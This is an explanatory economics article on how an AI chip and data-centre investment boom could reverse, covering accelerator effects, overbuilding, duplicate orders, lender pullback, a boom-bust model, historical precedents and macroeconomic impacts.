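Suppose cloud companies own 100 units of compute and replace a fifth of their existing stock each year. If demand doubles in a year, they buy 100 units to expand and 20 to replace old chips, or 120 in total. The next year, demand grows by 30%, from 200 to 260 units, so they need 60 units for growth and 40 for replacement. Purchases fall by 17% to 100, although demand is still rising.

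| Year | Stock at the start | Growth in demand | Bought for growth | Bought for replacement | Total purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100% | 100 | 20 | 120 |
| 2 | 200 | 30% | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| 3, growth continues | 260 | 30% | 78 | 52 | 130 |
| 3, growth stops | 260 | 0% | 0 | 52 | 52 |

If demand keeps growing at 30%, purchases pass their old peak within a year. The accelerator effect alone therefore causes only a temporary dip in purchases, unless growth keeps slowing.

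The growth needed to keep purchases level is

minimum growth = last year's purchases / current stock − replacement rate

In the example, the stock has to grow by 120/200 − 0.2, or 40%, to keep chip purchases level. The world's AI compute tripled in 2025, so with the same replacement rate it would have to grow by 53% in 2026 to keep purchases level. Keeping spending level takes more growth, because each dollar normally buys more compute every year. If new chips offered 30% more performance per dollar, the stock would have to grow by 75%. Epoch AI expected the stock to roughly triple again in 2026, which is far above either threshold.

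The effect is stronger further up the supply chain. A factory that can make 120 units needs no extra machines to make 100. A modest fall in chip purchases could therefore eliminate most of the orders an equipment maker such as ASML gets for expanding factories.

### Building too much to keep up with rivals

Goswami compares AI investment to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's best choice leaves both worse off. A company that invests too little may lose its place in the industry, while one that invests too much loses only money.

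For example, two labs might share a market worth $40 billion. Each can build a small data centre for $10 billion or a large one for $20 billion. If their data centres are the same size, they split the market evenly, but if one lab's is larger, that lab takes $35 billion. The table shows one lab's profit.

| | Rival builds small | Rival builds large |
|---|---|---|
| Lab builds small | $10bn | −$5bn |
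| Lab builds large | $15bn | $0 |

The lab earns $5 billion more by building large, whatever its rival does. Both labs therefore build large and earn nothing, although each could have earned $10 billion if neither had done so.

The dilemma depends on the market staying the same size. If the extra compute led to better models and the market grew to $60 billion, each lab would earn $10 billion after building large. Overinvestment would then be a much weaker explanation for the size of the build-out.

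Evidence on whether existing capacity is fully used is mixed. Less than 1% of rentable data-centre space in Northern Virginia, the largest American market, was empty in 2024. But Goswami also reports that ordinary companies often use well under half the capacity of their own AI chips. The newest chips can be scarce while older ones that these companies bought sit partly idle.

Competition can also reduce profits after the build-out. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) warned in April that lower expected profit margins could reduce investment even if AI delivered its promised productivity gains.

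### Duplicate orders and late factories

In a shortage, buyers have a reason to order more than they need. A buyer that needs 120 units and expects to receive two thirds of its order will ask for 180. Some may place the same order with two suppliers and cancel the slower one. Suppliers cannot easily tell these orders from real demand.

When supply improves, buyers go back to ordering what they need. If they now need 100 units, their orders fall by 44%, from 180 to 100, even though their needs have fallen by only 17%.

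Nobody has published a count of duplicate orders for AI hardware. The conditions for them exist, since memory makers cannot meet demand and Amazon has been taking delivery of racks early for fear of losing them to other buyers. But a buyer that has to pay for everything it orders has little reason to order twice, so duplicates are more likely in short-term memory orders than in Nvidia's largest contracts.

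Inflated orders do lasting harm if suppliers build factories to meet them. Factories take so long to build that the new capacity may open after buyers have cancelled. A chip factory costs nearly as much to run half empty as full, so its owner will usually cut prices to keep it busy. TSMC has been fairly cautious about adding capacity. In October it raised its sales forecast but left its 2026 capital budget unchanged.

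### When lenders withdraw

Plentiful new chips push down rental prices, which lowers the value of the chips that neoclouds have pledged as security for loans. Lenders then want borrowers to put in more of their own money. With $1 billion of its own, a neocloud can buy $5 billion of chips if lenders cover 80% of the price, but only $2.5 billion if they cover 60%. This change in loan terms can halve its orders even if it keeps all its customers.

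If some neoclouds default, their lenders will try to sell the chips or rent them out. That pushes rents down again and weakens the remaining borrowers.

The table adds these effects to the accelerator one at a time. The numbers are illustrative.

| What happens | Orders in year 1 | Orders in year 2 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand growth slows from 100% to 30% | 120 | 100 | 17% |
| Buyers also placed duplicate orders in year 1 | 180 | 100 | 44% |
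| Suppliers delivered 140 units in year 1, leaving buyers with 20 spare | 180 | 80 | 56% |
| Borrowers, who place a quarter of the orders, halve theirs | 180 | 70 | 61% |

In the last row, deliveries fall by half, from 140 to 70, but compute in use still grows by 25% because buyers install their spare chips as well as the new ones.

These events could happen in a different order. Credit tightened for some AI companies in October 2026, while chip rents were still high. 凤凰网's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report, reports that CoreWeave's bonds fell and two Australian data-centre companies suspended their stock market listings.

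The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and says this makes stress more likely to spread. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) says circular deals make it hard to judge the underlying demand. A lender that cannot tell which borrowers have real customers may stop lending to all of them. So far, though, the Bank of England has seen only limited spillovers between markets.

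### A model of booms and busts

Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter?*, show how investment could produce booms and busts without any outside shock. Their basic model has three equations:

change in supply = *b* × investment − *d* × supply

change in demand = *r* × demand × (1 − demand / market size) − *α* × supply × demand

change in investment = *α* × supply × demand − *c* × investment

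Investment creates supply, which wears out over time. Demand grows towards the size of the market but falls as customers get what they want. Sales depend on both supply and demand. Investment fades over time unless sales attract more of it.

The important parameter is *α*, which sets how quickly supply satisfies demand and how strongly sales attract investment. With the values Roman and Bertolotti chose, the market behaves in one of three ways.

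| Value of *α* | Result |
|---|---|
| Below 0.001 | Investment is too weak and supply dies out |
| Between 0.001 and about 0.005 | Supply, demand and investment settle at steady levels |
| Above about 0.005 | All three rise and fall in a repeating cycle |

The cycle comes from the delay between investment and new supply. Strong sales attract investment, but much of the resulting supply arrives after customers have bought what they want. Sales and investment then fall until demand recovers.

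The full model links ten technologies, each to about five others. Demand for one technology enlarges the market for related ones, just as better AI models enlarge the market for chips. At an *α* of 0.001, the linked markets settle if this effect spreads slowly. If it spreads five times as fast, they go through irregular booms and busts, many larger than the last, until demand collapses to zero.

These booms and busts are chaotic, so two simulations that begin with demand only 0.01 apart soon follow very different paths. If real markets behaved this way, nobody could predict the date of a crash far ahead. Networks in which most links run through a few technologies become unstable sooner. This may be a concern for the AI industry, which relies heavily on Nvidia and TSMC, although the model's links connect technologies rather than companies.

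The model is based on very little AI data. Roman and Bertolotti chose its parameter values to illustrate different kinds of behaviour. Their main evidence for the booms and busts is a visual resemblance to sales of NFTs, a type of digital collectible, between 2017 and 2021. They use data on chips and language models only to illustrate how technologies grow and level off.

The model also assumes that demand disappears once it is met and then slowly returns, like hunger after a meal. This poorly describes a company that uses AI to write code every day. The equations leave out prices, debt and expectations too. Roman and Bertolotti conclude that a new AI winter, a collapse in funding like that of the 1980s, is plausible but not inevitable. Their model gives only general support for its plausibility, because nobody knows the value of *α* for AI.

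### Railways, fibre and memory chips

Earlier investment booms are a better guide to how large a fall could be. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) projects that American AI infrastructure will cost an average of 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032. That would be a larger share of GDP than the country spent on its canal, railway, electrification, highway or telecom booms. Spending would fall short of this projection if orders collapsed.

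| Boom | Spending | Fall | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1840s | About 7% of national income at the 1847 peak | Shares lost about two thirds of their value from 1845 to 1850 | About 6,000 miles of railway |
| US telecoms, 1996–2002 | Investment in communications equipment rose from $62bn to over $135bn a year by 2000 | Prices of long-distance capacity fell by about 90%; the Nasdaq fell 78% | Over 80 million miles of fibre |
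| Memory chips, 2022–2023 | Micron's sales reached $30.8bn in its 2022 financial year | Sales halved to $15.5bn the next year | The factories; sales recovered to $25.1bn in 2024 |

British railway shares peaked in 1845, but construction spending peaked two years later. Investors had bought many of the shares in instalments, so companies could keep demanding money from them after prices fell. Even so, about a third of the mileage that Parliament approved during the boom was never built. Contracts could delay a fall in AI spending, much as the instalments did for railways.

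The telecom boom relied on a false forecast. *The Capex Cycle* (2026), a research note that compares the boom with AI, traces the forecast to one company's claim that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days. At that rate, traffic would have grown about 2,000-fold in three years. It actually doubled about once a year, which made it grow eightfold. That was very fast growth, but far too little to fill the cables.

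Equipment makers added to the boom by lending to their customers. Lucent committed about $8.1 billion to such loans, and the whole industry perhaps $25 billion to $33 billion by late 2000. Carriers such as WorldCom and Global Crossing then went bankrupt, and American telecom companies roughly halved their capital spending by 2003. Goswami cites estimates that 85% to 95% of the fibre was unused at the peak, and the excess took about a decade to absorb. Cheap capacity later helped streaming and cloud computing grow, but Cisco's shares did not regain their 2000 high until December 2025.

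The 2022 downturn in memory chips is the closest precedent for a sudden drop in orders. Phone and computer makers had built up large stocks of chips during the pandemic shortage. When their sales weakened, they used up those stocks before ordering more. Micron's revenue fell by half in a year, even though people were still using phones and computers.

### How AI differs from the earlier booms

Customers already use and pay for AI capacity, which makes the AI boom safer than the telecom boom in one important respect. Cloud companies are turning away business because they lack chips, whereas most of the fibre was unused when the telecom market crashed. WorldCom and several other carriers also committed accounting fraud, while the dispute over how long AI chips last is about estimates that companies disclose.

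In June, *The Capex Cycle* described funding as the decisive difference, because the largest companies paid for most of their AI spending with cash from their existing businesses. Their combined spending now exceeds the cash from their operations, so that advantage has since shrunk.

The short life of chips makes AI investment riskier, but it also shortens any surplus. Suppose an industry has 40% more capacity than it needs and demand stops growing. If owners retire 20% of their capacity each year, the surplus disappears in about a year and a half. If they retire only 3% a year, as they might with fibre cables, it lasts about eleven years. Chip orders could therefore recover much sooner than fibre orders did, but less of the original investment would be left for later users. The buildings, power connections and software would last longest.

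Ordinary shareholders also face more risk than in 2000. The ten largest companies made up about 41% of the S&P 500 when *The Capex Cycle* appeared, compared with about 27% in 2000. Many of them depend on AI, so a fall in their share prices would hurt even people who own only a broad index fund.

### What could limit the fall

Cheaper compute would attract new uses. AI users could respond faster than internet users did after 2000, because software can start using spare chips within days. But no one would need to order new chips until the idle ones were in use.

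Rich companies could buy hardware from neoclouds that fail. This would limit lenders' losses and keep the chips running. It would not help Nvidia much, since a hyperscaler that buys second-hand chips needs fewer new ones.

Falling memory prices would also let buyers get more capacity for the same budget. Compute would then grow faster than spending, though memory makers would lose revenue.

Binding contracts would slow the fall in spending, but they could deepen a surplus by forcing companies to accept chips they no longer need.

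Governments could buy compute for defence, public services or research. Roman and Bertolotti recommend that they spend more on basic AI research during downturns. But if the industry were investing $1 trillion a year, replacing a quarter of that would take $250 billion a year. The Bank of England also warns that rising public debt leaves governments less able to respond to shocks. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout for AI companies in November 2025.

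### Effects on the wider economy

A fall in AI investment would reduce American output by much less than the lost spending, because most of the equipment comes from abroad. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) uses the Federal Reserve's main model of the US economy to estimate that the data-centre build-out has raised GDP by only about 0.3%. Data-centre spending in the third quarter of 2026 exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but he assumes that imports made up three quarters of this, or about 1% of GDP.

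Rising share prices have added about as much to GDP as the AI build-out has, because people spend more when their investments gain value. Together, the two have raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points.

If both went into reverse, growth in Furman's model would fall by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter of a point in the second, "nothing resembling a recession". The loss could stay small partly because AI has pushed up interest rates and held back other investment. Private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres has fallen from 16.8% to 16.1% of GDP since 2023–24. If AI investment fell, lower interest rates could help housing and other industries recover.

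The model treats a bust as roughly a boom in reverse. A real bust could be worse, because companies default when prices fall, and rising prices have no equivalent effect.

Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by looking at household wealth. It uses an estimate that Americans cut their yearly spending by 2.7 cents for each dollar their shares lose in value. A loss of $3 trillion would reduce consumption by about $81 billion, or 0.2% of GDP. A loss of $20 trillion would reduce it by $540 billion, or 1.6%, which could be enough to cause a recession.

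Atlanta Fed economists Mitra and Rapach (2026) studied larger market falls in *Downside Risk to the Stock Market and Consumption*. They project that drops of 25%, 35% and 50% in the S&P 500 would substantially reduce American consumption. Furman's mild result therefore depends on how far share prices fall.

| Scenario | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| US build-out ends and AI stock gains disappear (Furman) | US growth about 0.5 points lower in the first year and 0.25 in the second |
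| Moderate fall in AI shares and tighter credit (IMF, October 2025) | World growth 0.4% lower |
| AI boom turns into a bust (IMF, October 2026) | World growth up to 1.3 points lower in 2028 |

The IMF's milder estimate appears in *Global Economy Shakes Off Tariff Shock Amid Tech-Driven Boom* (2026). In the harsher estimate, AI disappoints or earns much less than investors expect. American investment falls, share prices plunge, the dollar weakens and Asian exports suffer. The IMF presents this as a possibility but does not say how likely it is.

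The IMF's main forecast assumes that the boom in AI demand will moderate, but still shows world growth rising from 3.1% in 2026 to 3.4% in 2027 (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*). In the IMF's view, slower growth in AI demand need not cause a global downturn.

Asian exporters would probably suffer more than the United States if orders collapsed. Part of the cut in American spending would fall on imported chips, which would reduce sales for chipmakers in South Korea and Taiwan rather than American GDP. South Korea's exports in September were more than 80% higher than a year earlier, and 凤凰网 reports that booming exports have hidden weak consumer spending across much of Asia.
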